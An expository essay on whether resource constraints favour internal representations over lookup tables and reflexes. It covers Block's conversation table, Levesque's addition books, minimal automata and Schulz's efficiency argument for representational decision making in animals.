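# Whether resource constraints favour or disfavour internal representations

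## Behaviour, mechanism, representation and cost

Cognitive scientists often explain how a person, animal or machine manages a task by supposing that something inside it stands for something outside it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls these inner stand-ins mental representations and treats them as central to the field but open to dispute. Part of the dispute arises because a system can often manage without them. A stored table of answers may produce the same behaviour, and so may a set of reflexes, which link a perceived stimulus directly to a response. These mechanisms differ in the resources needed to build, run and learn them, so evolution and training may favour one over another even where the behaviour is identical. It is not obvious in advance whether scarce resources tend to produce representations or eliminate them.

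Whether resource constraints favour internal representations matters more to some theories of mind than to others. Shea (2018) explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett ascribe beliefs and desires to a whole person based on how that person behaves, without committing to particular physical items inside. Other theories require the right internal organisation as well as the right behaviour, so a machine that looked up every reply in a vast table would have no mind, however well it conversed. On these theories, behaviour is poor evidence of a mind unless something ties it to internal organisation, as resource constraints might. If every way of producing some behaviour with limited resources involves representations, then the behaviour is evidence that a creature with those limits has representations.

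### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Three devices each accept two whole numbers from 0 to 999 and display their product. The first stores all million answers and looks up the right one. The second does long multiplication in columns, using a stored table of the hundred single-digit products and a rule for carrying. The third repeatedly adds one number to itself. A system's input-output behaviour is what it does in response to every possible sequence of inputs, regardless of how it does it. The three devices have the same input-output behaviour, so they are functionally equivalent. Delay is treated below as a cost, not as part of the output. The definition covers sequences because a system with memory can respond differently to the same input. For example, pressing a lamp's single button turns it on or off depending on earlier presses.

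Shea also uses multiplication to make the point that an input-output mapping does not specify how a system produces its output, although there is a fact about which method a given system uses. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given behaviour, so psychologists need a further constraint to infer the mechanism. They propose using the mind's limited resources as that constraint.

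A similar problem arises with selection. If an engineer, or evolution, keeps or discards the three multipliers according to how many answers they get right, all three get the same score, which gives no basis for choosing between them. Which of them survives then depends on chance, on which appeared first, or on some property besides the answers, such as cost.

### How cost breaks the tie

Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, separates a strategy, which specifies a choice for every eventuality, from a program, which implements the strategy and uses up resources in doing so. He values programs by a formula that, with slightly simplified notation, reads

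V(π) = U(π) − C(π)/β.

Here π is a program, and U(π) measures how well it does its task in a given environment. C(π) is the amount of some resource it uses, such as time steps or molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. The factor β converts that amount into the units of success, and when β is large, each unit of the resource counts for little. Icard thinks of this resource use as an opportunity cost, because energy that goes into one process is not available for another.

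Now let two programs be functionally equivalent and succeed equally well, so that U(π₁) = U(π₂). Subtracting one value from the other leaves

V(π₁) − V(π₂) = [C(π₂) − C(π₁)]/β.

The difference is positive whenever π₁ uses fewer resources, and β changes its size but not its sign. If both programs have a success of 10 and their costs are 2 and 6, their values are 9 and 7 when β is 2, and 9.98 and 9.94 when β is 100. At β = 100, π₁ still has the higher value, but the advantage is so small that chance could easily outweigh it in a small population.

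If success differs, the more costly program can win if its extra success exceeds its extra cost divided by β. This is a different explanation for the same outcome, so any real case requires checking whether the competing programs behaved alike. Icard also describes a hard limit, which rules out every program above a fixed budget and ignores differences in cost among the rest. Such a limit breaks a tie between equivalent programs only if one of them exceeds the budget.

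The formula ranks mechanisms but does not guarantee that the best one appears. Icard takes seriously Herbert Simon's objection that the mind's solutions to hard problems are somewhat arbitrary, and later work suggesting that the search for an optimum may be as intractable for evolution as for an individual. He also warns that any behaviour is optimal on some analysis. Fixing a single β for all the programs under comparison severely limits how far a theorist can invent costs to suit the behaviour. Even so, an explanation that appeals to cost is worth little unless there is independent reason to think that the resource was scarce.

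### Four resources that pull apart

"Cost" covers at least four things. Time is the delay between input and response. Energy is what a mechanism uses while running or merely staying ready. Hardware includes neurons, wiring and memory. Learning data are the examples a system must meet before it gets things right. Icard does not class data as a cognitive resource, but he considers them relevant to how well things go for an agent. The four are not independent; for example, longer and thicker neural wiring uses more energy.

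Reducing the use of one resource can increase the use of another. The multiplier with a million stored answers needs a single step. Long multiplication stores only a hundred entries but needs nine single-digit products and some adding, perhaps twenty steps. Suppose each step counts as one unit of resource use and each stored entry as a hundred-thousandth of a unit. The big table then uses 11 units and long multiplication about 20. If each stored entry counts ten times as much, the table uses 101 units and long multiplication still uses about 20, so the ranking reverses even though neither device has changed.

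The comparison also depends on the amount of learning data needed. A learner that fills the table from experience must see all million pairs, whereas one that has mastered long multiplication can answer pairs it has never seen. Responding correctly to inputs that were absent during learning is called generalisation. Icard gives a biological example of a similar conflict. If the same neurons are used to recognise both words and colours, learning is faster, but the two tasks interfere with each other when the brain attempts them together. Anyone claiming that "limited resources" favour some mechanism therefore needs to specify which resource is limited.

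### Neural networks and training

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it, and each unit adds up what it receives and passes on a result. Units usually form layers, with "hidden" layers between input and output. In a feedforward network, signals pass through the layers once; a recurrent network has loops, so earlier activity affects later activity. Training usually begins with random weights. Gradient descent then repeatedly compares the outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Researchers can also evolve networks by making altered copies and keeping those that score best. In both cases, the error or score normally depends only on the outputs.

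Even a very small network can produce the same behaviour with different internal activity. Suppose one input unit feeds one hidden unit, which feeds one output unit, and the task is to multiply the input by 4. Any two weights whose product is 4 do this perfectly, such as 1 and 4, 2 and 2, or 8 and ½, but the hidden unit's activity differs up to eightfold across these three solutions. If training adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights, their penalties are 17, 8 and 64.25. The weights 2 and 2 have the lowest penalty of all possible solutions, tied with −2 and −2.

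Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a general version of this for networks with two layers of weights and linear units. When weight size is not penalised, hidden activity can take almost any form. They arranged the activity for a set of items into the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. When the weights are as small as possible, the hidden activity is fixed except for rotations and reflections, and the training data determine which items resemble each other inside the network. Requiring the network to withstand random disturbance of its weights also forces the hidden activity to reflect the task, but requiring robustness to noisy inputs or good generalisation does not. Simulations of nonlinear networks supported these findings. Weight size is an abstract cost, not a direct measure of energy or wiring, but minimising it does select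 among networks that produce the same outputs. This determines the form of the hidden activity, not whether a system has representations at all, since in this field any pattern of hidden activity counts as a "representation".

Networks that behave identically can differ internally for reasons other than cost. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into a colour, so a single picture shows a network's entire behaviour. Both produce the same image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce that image. The evolved network uses largely separate machinery for separate features of the picture, while the trained network splits what should be a single feature into redundant pieces and tangles them with others.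 Kumar and colleagues suspect that pursuing a single fixed objective causes this disorder, so the way a network was found is an alternative explanation wherever cost seems the obvious one.

### Two senses of representation

Icard distinguishes a minimal sense of "representation" from a robust one. In the minimal sense, which this report uses, a representation is an internal state that mediates between input and action and carries information the current input lacks. The push-button lamp has such a state, because the position of its two-position switch indicates whether the number of past presses is odd or even, which the latest press alone does not reveal. Computer scientists call such a device a two-state automaton. Icard measures the memory cost of a behaviour by the number of states in the smallest automaton that produces it, and notes that a physical system needs energy to maintain distinct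 states. A lamp that kept a full record of its presses and recounted them each time would behave identically but would have many more states to maintain. No lamp can behave this way without any internal state unless something outside it keeps the record.

A representation in the strong sense is a stable internal state that guides behaviour because it stands for something in the world. Shea's account requires identifiable physical items, which he calls vehicles, whose relations to distant features of the environment the system exploits in carrying out its functions. Correlation is not enough, because a pattern of neural firing correlates with many things at once, usually most strongly with other neural firing. A representation can also be wrong. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the rat is, and if they fire for the wrong place, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and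 misses the food. Shea adds that if a system works out the colour of small patches first and the motion of whole surfaces afterwards, a mistake about colour should lead to mistakes about motion, but not the reverse.

A signal can be a representation in the strong sense without being one in the weak sense. Icard's example is the frog, whose retina contains cells that respond to small, dark, moving objects and trigger a flick of the tongue. He is willing to call this signal a representation of something like a fly. But the signal depends on light now reaching the eye, so it need not carry anything that the current input lacks.

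### When everything has a model

The question becomes empty if "representation" is defined too loosely. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that, according to its title, shows that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome within bounds, as a thermostat does. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that "model" here means only that the regulator's state is a function of the state of the system it regulates. If a golf green slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, a putter stuck at 63 degrees is a good regulator, and since a constant is a function, it is also a "model" of where the hole is. Later versions from control theory require more, including a separate state of the controller for each state of the environment, but Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension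 spring can meet their conditions on bumpy ground. He suggests that the missing element is prediction that the system can use to guide its behaviour.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as inputs arrive. They accept that this interpretation can be trivial. It applies to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, but also to a doorstop, which has a single belief that never changes. On their account, the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. Because the theorem applies even to doorstops, it cannot show that a mechanism that uses few resources contains representations in the strong sense.

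At the other extreme, Hutto and Myin (2012), in *Radicalizing Enactivism*, deny that basic minds involve content, which is what a representation is about. They explain basic cognition by the interaction of organism and surroundings, reserve content for minds shaped by culture, and challenge their opponents with what they call the Hard Problem of Content. Roberts (2013), in a review of the book, reads the view as allowing content only in the most linguistically sophisticated processes. Someone who agrees with Hutto and Myin can still accept that a rat has internal states that carry information about the past. The dispute is over whether such states have content, and a finding that they require few resources would not settle it.

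### Costly extras or compact substitutes

An internal representation takes energy to maintain and time to consult, so it is natural to expect a creature to link stimulus directly to response whenever it can. This expectation fits least well with what Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called representation-hungry problems, which involve absent or abstract features and seem to require more than current input.

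Resource constraints might instead favour representations, because one representation can replace many separate links between stimuli and responses. The philosopher Armin Schulz has developed this idea into an argument from efficiency. Icard compares the real frog with one that has an independent pathway from every possible pattern of light to the muscles of its tongue. The second frog would need far more neural hardware, and it would learn nothing about one pattern from its experience with another. The real frog can ignore a fly's exact speed and angle, because a signal with two values, fly or no fly, is enough for what it does next. The saving depends on having many patterns to group together. In a creature with two stimuli and one response, an intermediate signal would just be an extra part that used energy.

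## The lookup table that answers every question

Conversation is far more complex than the behaviour of a creature with two stimuli and one response. The number of things a person might type in an hour is enormous but finite, and in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply to each of them. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

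### Block's machine

Block's programmers start by listing every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. A smaller version stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

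The machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent even if a cosmic accident had assembled it, because its processing is so elementary. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He allows that Martians who talked as we do could be intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were quite different from ours. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

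Block's machine has internal states. The same question can call for different answers at different points in a conversation, so the machine has to keep track of its place in the tree. That place is a representation in the weak sense. But the tree has a separate place for every possible conversation so far, so no state is shared by a group of conversations, such as all those in which the judge has mentioned rain.

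Block considers the objection that the machine is too big to exist. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible strings. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer for his purpose, but it does not help anyone who wants to know what a real creature or computer has inside it. Block also says that memory-saving tricks would only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

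### Adding twenty numbers

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Searle concluded that the right behaviour does not guarantee understanding. In a 2009 reply, *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque asks what the book would have to contain, and replaces conversation with a task simple enough to analyse completely.

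In Levesque's version, a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. Book A has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels, ending in a printed total. The book therefore contains (10^10)^20 = 10^200 totals. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store 10^100 totals. A partial book with 10^20 entries, roughly the limit of storage when he was writing, would cover a randomly chosen list with a probability of 10^−180.

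Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a table of the hundred sums of two single digits, and four procedures:

1. Look up the sum of two digits.
2. Use the first procedure three times to add a digit to a three-digit running total.
3. Use the second procedure on each of the twenty digits in a column.
4. Work through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest.

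The whole job takes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 lookups. Levesque also describes two books in between. Book D handles digits in pairs, and Book C uses a device that stores the sum of any two ten-digit numbers.

| Book | Stored sums | Lookups per list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^200 | 1 |
| C | 10^20 | 20, plus the carrying |
| D | 10,000 | 300 |
| B | 100 | 600 |

Going from Book A to Book C costs a couple of dozen extra steps and cuts the storage by a factor of 10^180.

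Levesque holds that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even without realising that the symbols are numbers. Books C and D also teach addition, in a larger base than ten. Book A, the lookup table, does not teach addition, but it cannot exist. Without lookup, he argues, the only way to add is to take the numbers apart, combine stored sums and put the results together, and any procedure that does this for lists of any length deserves the name "addition". He infers that nobody could fake unrestricted Chinese conversation either, since it is harder than adding twenty numbers.

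The argument depends mainly on the claim that only one option is left, which Levesque supports with examples rather than a proof. The step to Chinese is even weaker, because nobody knows what a workable book for Chinese would look like. Knowing how to add is also different from having representations. The case does show that a modest increase in time can save an immense amount of memory, and that the short method relies on intermediate results (the running total and the carry) that Book A never uses.

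### Why exponential growth matters

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, generalises the point about size. Complexity theory studies how the resources needed for a task grow with the size n of the input. Polynomial growth, such as n or n², is usually manageable, while exponential growth, such as 2^n, soon becomes unmanageable. Aaronson thinks philosophers should care about this distinction because it is more useful than either a finer or a coarser one. The difference between n steps and 2n steps depends on details of the technology, while the difference between finite and infinite ignores most of what matters in practice, since even Block's table is finite.

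Aaronson applies this to the Turing test. If no conversation exceeds, say, 10^20 bits, a finite table can hold the right response to every possible history. So anyone who claims that a computer could never pass the test must say something about resources. Aaronson also describes a common reply to Searle, that we could explain how a compact program converses so well only by supposing that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. If so, two programs could behave identically and yet only the smaller one be sentient, because it was small. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it.

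The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is also crude. As Aaronson notes, an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps is much faster in practice than one that takes n^10000. An animal or a computer faces inputs of some particular size, so the number of steps at that size matters as well as the rate of growth.

Dennett had already suggested a version of the proposal to Block, that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his main point, since it sets a condition on internal processing. He also described a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. Running it for longer means solving the same equations again, with no exponential growth, yet Block doubts that it would be thinking. It would still have many representations, but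 of particles rather than the things you were talking about. So even if a compact program needs representations, they may not be of the things it talks about.

### How many states a behaviour needs

A much smaller task shows more exactly what a compact mechanism has to store. Suppose a device must decide whether a string of 20 binary digits contains an even number of 1s. A lookup table needs a row for each string, or 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows. A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can instead read the digits one at a time. It starts in "even", stays in the same state when it reads a 0, and switches when it reads a 1. Given 1011, it goes to odd, odd, even and odd, and answers "odd". It takes 20 steps to read 20 digits. A twenty-first digit would double the number of rows in the table but add only one step for the machine.

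Like the push-button lamp, this machine is a finite automaton, with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. Icard uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem to find the smallest number of states that a behaviour requires. Two input histories can share a state if every possible continuation would produce the same outputs after both, and otherwise they need separate states. The parity machine should respond to whatever follows 11 just as it would if the same digits followed 0, so 11 and 0 can share a state. It must give different answers after 0 and after 1, so those two cannot. Every history can share a state with either 0 or 1, so the machine needs exactly two states. A device that kept a separate state for every string of up to 20 digits would have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^20 = 2,097,151 states.

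Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, work through a parity machine whose four states reduce to two when states that respond identically to every future input are merged. They prove that any two deterministic systems with the same complete behaviour reduce to the same minimal machine. Behaviour alone therefore fixes how many distinctions about the past a system must preserve, and resource constraints can only affect how many more it keeps. The number of states doesn't directly measure hardware, though. Twenty-one bits of memory are enough to label all 2,097,151 states, and most of a table's memory goes to storing an answer for each label.

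If the behaviour is free to change, a penalty on states can also remove states that serve a function. Icard's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. A strategy called Trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. It needs two states, to record whether a defection has happened, while Always Cooperate needs only one. Against an opponent who plays Trigger, both strategies earn 12, because nobody ever defects. If 1 is deducted for each state, Trigger is left with 10 and Always Cooperate with 11, so a player does better without the memory. The two strategies are not functionally equivalent, but they would behave differently only after a defection. Where selection depends on what actually happens, a penalty on states can remove a record that matters only in situations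 that never arise. Here the advantage doesn't last, because the opponent can now gain by always defecting.

The parity machine's two states, like the positions of the lamp's switch, are representations in the weak sense, but they are necessary only because the digits arrive one at a time. If all 20 digits were available at once, a circuit could find the answer in five rounds using 19 simple gates, each signalling whether its two inputs differ. This circuit is tiny, and none of its internal signals carries information that isn't in the current input. A mechanism can therefore be compact without having representations even in the weak sense.

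Whether the machine's two states represent anything in the strong sense depends on how it is connected to the world. If it sits inside a robot that moves between two rooms, and each 1 marks a trip through the doorway, its state corresponds to the room the robot is in. If the robot uses that state to find its charger, and a missed signal sends it to the wrong room, then the state guides behaviour by standing for a location and can misrepresent it. Shea's account would plausibly count that state as a representation. If the same machine sits on a bench and receives arbitrary digits, its states have no location to stand for. The machine needs a minimum of two states in both cases. Icard likewise cautions that complex behaviour may require many distinct internal states without requiring representations in the stronger sense.

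### What program length can rule out

An observer who sees only a device's answers cannot rule out a lookup table, because a big enough table can match any finite set of answers. Harwood points out in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* that the observer can learn more from the length of the program inside. A table must grow to cover every input the observer tries, while a program that computes the function stays the same length.

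Harwood calculates the size of the smallest possible table, allowing it to use short codes for strings that occur often. Under the best code, a string that makes up a fraction p of the entries takes log₂(1/p) bits. If N tests involve 2N different strings, the table needs at least 2N log₂ 2N bits, plus a program to search it. For a thousand tests, that is about 22,000 bits, so a 10,000-bit program that passes all of them cannot be a table.

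The figure depends on Harwood's definition, under which a lookup table stores both inputs and outputs. For the parity task, such a table needs 23 bits per row, or about 24 million bits in all. But a list of only the answers, in the numerical order of the inputs, takes 1,048,576 bits, and most people would call that a lookup table too. The bound therefore excludes fewer designs than it seems to.

Even when the test excludes a table, the program may compute some other function that agrees on the inputs tried so far. It may also be a hybrid. To square the last digit of a number, for example, a program could isolate the digit by a rule and then look up its square in a table of ten rows. Harwood counts this as computing the function, since the rule captures something about it. Excluding a table also leaves every other mechanism possible, with or without representations. Harwood's broader question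 is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be organised like one, and he describes his result as a very weak step in that direction.

### A table made from a mind

The arguments from size mostly concede that Block's table would be mindless if it existed, but McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, does not. If cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table of its responses to every possible conversation, without programmers thinking up the replies. McDermott regards such a table as an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence, except that it stops working when the hour is up. He suggests that the table seems stupid because people concentrate on the trivial lookup procedure and forget the table itself. He argues only that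 Block is not entitled to assume the table would be mindless, and does not insist that it would be intelligent.

McDermott adds that the table would have to store delays as well as words. Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge with a watch would notice if she did not. When observers can time the replies, the time a reply takes is part of the behaviour as well as a resource the system uses.

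Kanai and Ma reach a similar conclusion. A fully expanded table would reduce to the same minimal machine as the system it copied, so anyone who thinks that consciousness depends only on that minimal structure cannot rule out consciousness in the table just because it is a table. Ruling it out would require identifying something beyond that structure that the table lacks.

For the parity task, McDermott's conversion would mean running the two-state machine on all 1,048,576 strings and storing the results. The answers stay the same, but the pattern of possible errors changes. A fault that flips the machine's state makes its running answer wrong for the rest of the string, whereas a fault in one row of the table makes only that row's answer wrong. Accounts like Shea's treat patterns of error as evidence of what a system represents, so on those accounts the conversion seems to remove a representation,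 whether or not a similar conversion would remove intelligence. McDermott's table is also as large as Block's, so his reply doesn't make such a table any more feasible.

### When stored answers are cheaper

The objection from size applies only to large tables. Levesque accepts that a device could look up the sum of any two ten-digit numbers, and that someone who used it in a single step would not thereby know how to add. Harwood notes that a table can be the shorter program when the inputs are few and the function is complicated. Block himself thought that a modest set of stored replies might be enough to reproduce ordinary human conversation, with its lapses of attention. He would add tricks like those used by Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA, which picked out words such as "father" and returned a stock question. A small table can also be enough for an animal that needs only a few reflexes,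 or a network that has to memorise only a few examples.

In the parity task, suppose that each step uses one unit of resources, each stored row uses 0.01 units, and the table receives the whole string at once. For n digits, the table uses 1 + 0.01 × 2^n units. The two-state machine uses n + 0.04 units, since its switching rule takes four rows. The machine therefore uses fewer units than the table once the string has ten or more digits.

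| Digits | Lookup table | Two-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.16 | 4.04 |
| 9 | 6.12 | 9.04 |
| 10 | 11.24 | 10.04 |
| 20 | 10,486.76 | 20.04 |

The table uses fewer resources up to nine digits. If time becomes scarce and each step counts as ten units, the table still uses fewer up to thirteen digits. This tenfold increase gains the table only four digits because each extra digit doubles the number of rows.

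For a twenty-digit string, a mixture of the two mechanisms uses fewer resources than either alone, with steps and rows weighted as they were originally. It cuts the string into pieces of seven, seven and six digits, looks up each piece in a single 128-row table, and combines the three answers in two further steps using a four-row table. That takes five steps and 132 rows, a weighted total of 6.32 units. Levesque's Book B similarly puts a small table of stored sums inside a general rule.

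## Many reflexes or one predator signal

The trade-off between stored answers and compact rules also arises in animals that rely on reflexes. Suppose a small mammal can detect a predator by sight, sound or smell, and should hide in each case. It could have a separate reflex for each sense, or all three senses could feed a single internal "predator" state that triggers hiding. The two arrangements are functionally equivalent if the animal hides on the same occasions either way.

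### Counting the links

Three reflexes need three links, one from each cue to the response. The shared state needs four, three from the cues and one to the response. With a single response, the shared state never saves a link, because m cues need m links without it and m + 1 with it.

This changes if the animal needs several responses to a predator, such as hiding, falling silent, speeding up the heart and slowing digestion. Separate reflexes need a link from every cue to every response, which makes m × n links for m cues and n responses. With the shared state, each cue and each response needs only one link, so the total is m + n.

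| Cues | Responses | Links with separate reflexes | Links with a shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 14 |

The shared state uses fewer links whenever (m − 1)(n − 1) is greater than 1. If the four responses always occur together, six links are enough instead of seven, because the three senses can trigger hiding, and the command to hide can trigger the other three responses. This stops working if the animal sometimes needs some responses without the others, for instance if it should freeze instead of hiding when it is far from its burrow, but its heart should speed up either way. A state that is not tied to any one response is then more useful.

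The predator state could be a representation in the strong sense. But like the frog's fly signal, it may depend entirely on current input, in which case it is not a representation in the weak sense. If it stays active after the predator disappears behind a bush, it is a representation in the weak sense too, but the animal then no longer behaves as it would with three simple reflexes.

### Schulz's argument from efficiency

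In *Efficient Cognition*, Schulz (2018) asks why some organisms came to rely on more than reflexes. *How a moderate form of evolutionary psychology can clarify the study of decision-making* (University of Kansas, 2018) describes a reflex in *P. barbatus* ants, which carry anything that smells of oleic acid, living or dead, to the refuse pile. In what Schulz calls representational decision making, the response depends on mental states downstream from perception. For example, a person who receives a job offer combines it with other information before responding.

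Schulz accepts in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* that representational decisions tend to be slower and need more concentration and attention. He thinks they can still be more efficient overall, because a purely reflexive organism often has to link many perceptions to the same response. A reflexive ape deciding whether to join a coalition would need one link for an offer that five higher-ranking apes make with a gesture, another for the same offer made with an eye movement, and more for offers from seven lower-ranking apes.

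Suppose there are ten ways for a coalition to look attractive and six ways to make an offer. Reflexes would need 60 links, one for each combination. The ape could instead have one state for "attractive coalition", with ten links leading in, and one for "offer", with six. Two more links would combine these states, and one would lead from there to acceptance. That makes 19 links. Intermediate states save links here even though there is only one response, because the response depends on two things. With only two ways of each kind, reflexes would need 4 links and intermediate states would need 7.

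Schulz also argues that representational decisions are easier to revise. If predators learn to dig up burrows, the mammal should climb a tree instead of hiding. With separate reflexes it has to change three links, but with a shared state it changes only the link from that state to the response. So even with a single response, where the shared state needs more links, it needs less relearning. Suppose each link uses one unit of resources per season, each changed link uses one more, and the delay from the extra step is equivalent to losing d units per season. If the right response changes c times a season, reflexes use 3 + 3c units and the shared state uses 4 + c + d. The shared state uses fewer units when c is greater than (1 + d)/2. If d is 0, that means more than one change every two seasons. If d is 5, because predators catch slower animals more often, it means more than three changes a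 season.

Some changes are harder with a shared state. If only the predators that the mammal smells can dig, it should climb when it smells one and hide when it sees or hears one. With separate reflexes it only has to change one link, but a shared state produces the same response to all three cues, so the animal would have to split the state or bypass it.

Schulz expects representational decision making to have the advantage over reflexes when the right response depends on more than a few perceptual states, when the organism can work out that response fairly easily, and when the environment changes fairly often. He thinks some social, spatial and causal problems are like this. An ape's coalitions change as the group changes, but the ape can often take its time choosing, using only a few variables such as its own rank and the coalition's size. Reflexes should have the advantage where a few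 reliable cues are enough, where speed matters most or where the environment is stable.

### States that specify what to do

The predator state is belief-like because it is about how the world is. Schulz, in *Foundations of the Investigation of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, calls decisions that use such states cognitive. He calls decisions conative if the organism consults an explicitly encoded rule about what to do, and the state that encodes the rule is desire-like. An organism can make either kind of decision without making the other. An organism that applies explicit rules to representations of the world is a full representational decision maker.

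Belief-like states save resources by grouping situations that call for the same response. Desire-like states depend on patterns in the organism's own reactions, according to the chapter *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making*, and save resources by letting it compute responses instead of storing them in a table. Suppose an animal should approach food when the smell of food is stronger than the smell of predators. If it distinguishes ten strengths of each smell, a table needs 100 entries, while a rule needs one comparison. This rule applies directly to perceptions, so the animal could use it without a belief-like state.

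A single neuron could make the same comparison without a table or an encoded rule for the animal to consult. The food smell would excite the neuron and the predator smell would inhibit it, so it would need only two inputs and one output, which is as compact as the explicit rule. The saving in this example comes from computing the answer, which may not require a desire-like representation.

### Environments that are hard to read

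Other philosophers explain representation by what it enables an organism to do. Godfrey-Smith's 1996 book chapter *Naturalism and teleology* proposes the Environmental Complexity Thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. Kim Sterelny developed this idea in 2003, and Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) sets out his account. Sterelny starts from a "detection system", which links one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when hairs on its head register a gust of air. Such a system takes few resources and works well in a "transparent" environment, where simple cues reliably indicate what matters. In a "translucent" environment, the relation between cues and what matters is more complicated. In a "hostile" one, other organisms exploit the cues, as when some predators lure fireflies by copying the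 flashes of their mates.

Sterelny describes two ways to improve on a detection system. One is robust tracking, which combines several cues. A reed warbler may judge whether an egg is a cuckoo's by the egg's size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and by whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. The other is response breadth, the ability to respond to the same thing in several ways. An animal that has registered a predator might flee, approach it or carry on more watchfully, perhaps depending on its own condition. An organism with both has what Sterelny calls decoupled representations, which track the world but do not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour.

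These two improvements correspond to the m cues and n responses in the count of links, so Sterelny's decoupled representations appear where the shared state saves the most links. But Sterelny explains them by the better decisions they allow. For example, a warbler that combines cues rejects more of the right eggs than one that relies on size alone. Schulz instead compares mechanisms that make the same decisions with different amounts of resources. The same animal could benefit from both better decisions and lower resource use, which makes it hard to tell which advantage selection acted on.

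Using a cue is worthwhile only if the benefits exceed the losses it brings. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths' *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024) uses a mathematical model to compare animals that use a cue with animals that ignore all cues and defend themselves constantly, like a jellyfish that never stops swimming briskly. Suppose a predator is present on 10 occasions out of 100, and an animal loses 50 units each time it misses a predator and 2 each time it hides unnecessarily. An animal that always hides loses 180 units. One that uses a cue and correctly stays out on 60 of the 90 safe occasions saves 120 of these. If it misses one predator, it loses 50 and is 70 units better off overall, before counting the resources its sensors use. If it misses three, it loses 150 and is worse off than the animal that always hides. Turner and colleagues confirm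 that cue users spread more easily in complex environments, which they define as those where the two kinds of error are similarly harmful. Cue users can also succeed when one error is considerably worse than the other, if they have a suitable bias, such as fleeing at weak signs of danger.

Sterelny does not extend his argument to desires. He thinks the parts of an organism have no reason to deceive one another, so internal signals should be transparent, and a fixed ranking of drives such as thirst is usually enough. Spurrett replies that signals can be ambiguous without any deception. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors for sugar, and an animal that knows it is cold still has to choose between shivering, huddling and moving somewhere warmer. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that preferences (states that rank the available actions) could have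 evolved before belief-like states. He points to computer programs that learn the value of each action in each situation without modelling how situations follow one another, but warns that their designers often solve the problem of perception for them.

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) argues that some representations are both descriptive and directive, and that these are more primitive than a descriptive and a directive representation joined together. A list of what is already in a shopping bag is descriptive because it should match the contents, while a shopping list is directive because the shopper should make the contents match it. If a predator always calls for the same responses, the mammal's shared state could be both at once, meaning roughly "predator, so hide", with nothing in the animal separating the fact from the instruction. When the same predator calls for different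 responses depending on the animal's needs or surroundings, a plain command to hide no longer works and a purely descriptive state becomes useful.

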